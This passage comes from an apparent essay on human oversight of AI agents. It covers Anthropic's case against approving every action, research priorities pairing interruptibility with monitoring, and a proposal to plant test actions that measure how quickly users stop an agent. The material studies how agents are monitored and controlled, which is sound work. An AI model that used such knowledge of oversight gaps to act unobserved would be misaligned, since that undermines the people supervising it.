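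Anthropic used these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports its view that such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents these rules would cover, but the value-of-review calculation supports the same conclusion for actions that are rarely harmful. It doesn't support dropping approval for fast, irreversible actions.

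In a statement of research priorities that followed an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to interrupt an agent and human oversight as separate principles. Each is of little use without the other, because someone has to notice a problem and be able to stop the agent in time. They list real-time monitoring and intervention among the priorities for research on agents.

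Watching an agent resembles the vigilance tasks described earlier more than answering prompts does, because a mistake can scroll past while the user looks away. An organisation that relies on users to interrupt the agent should therefore plant test actions in its visible activity. It should record how many people stop the agent and how long they take, because stopping it after the damage is done counts as a miss.
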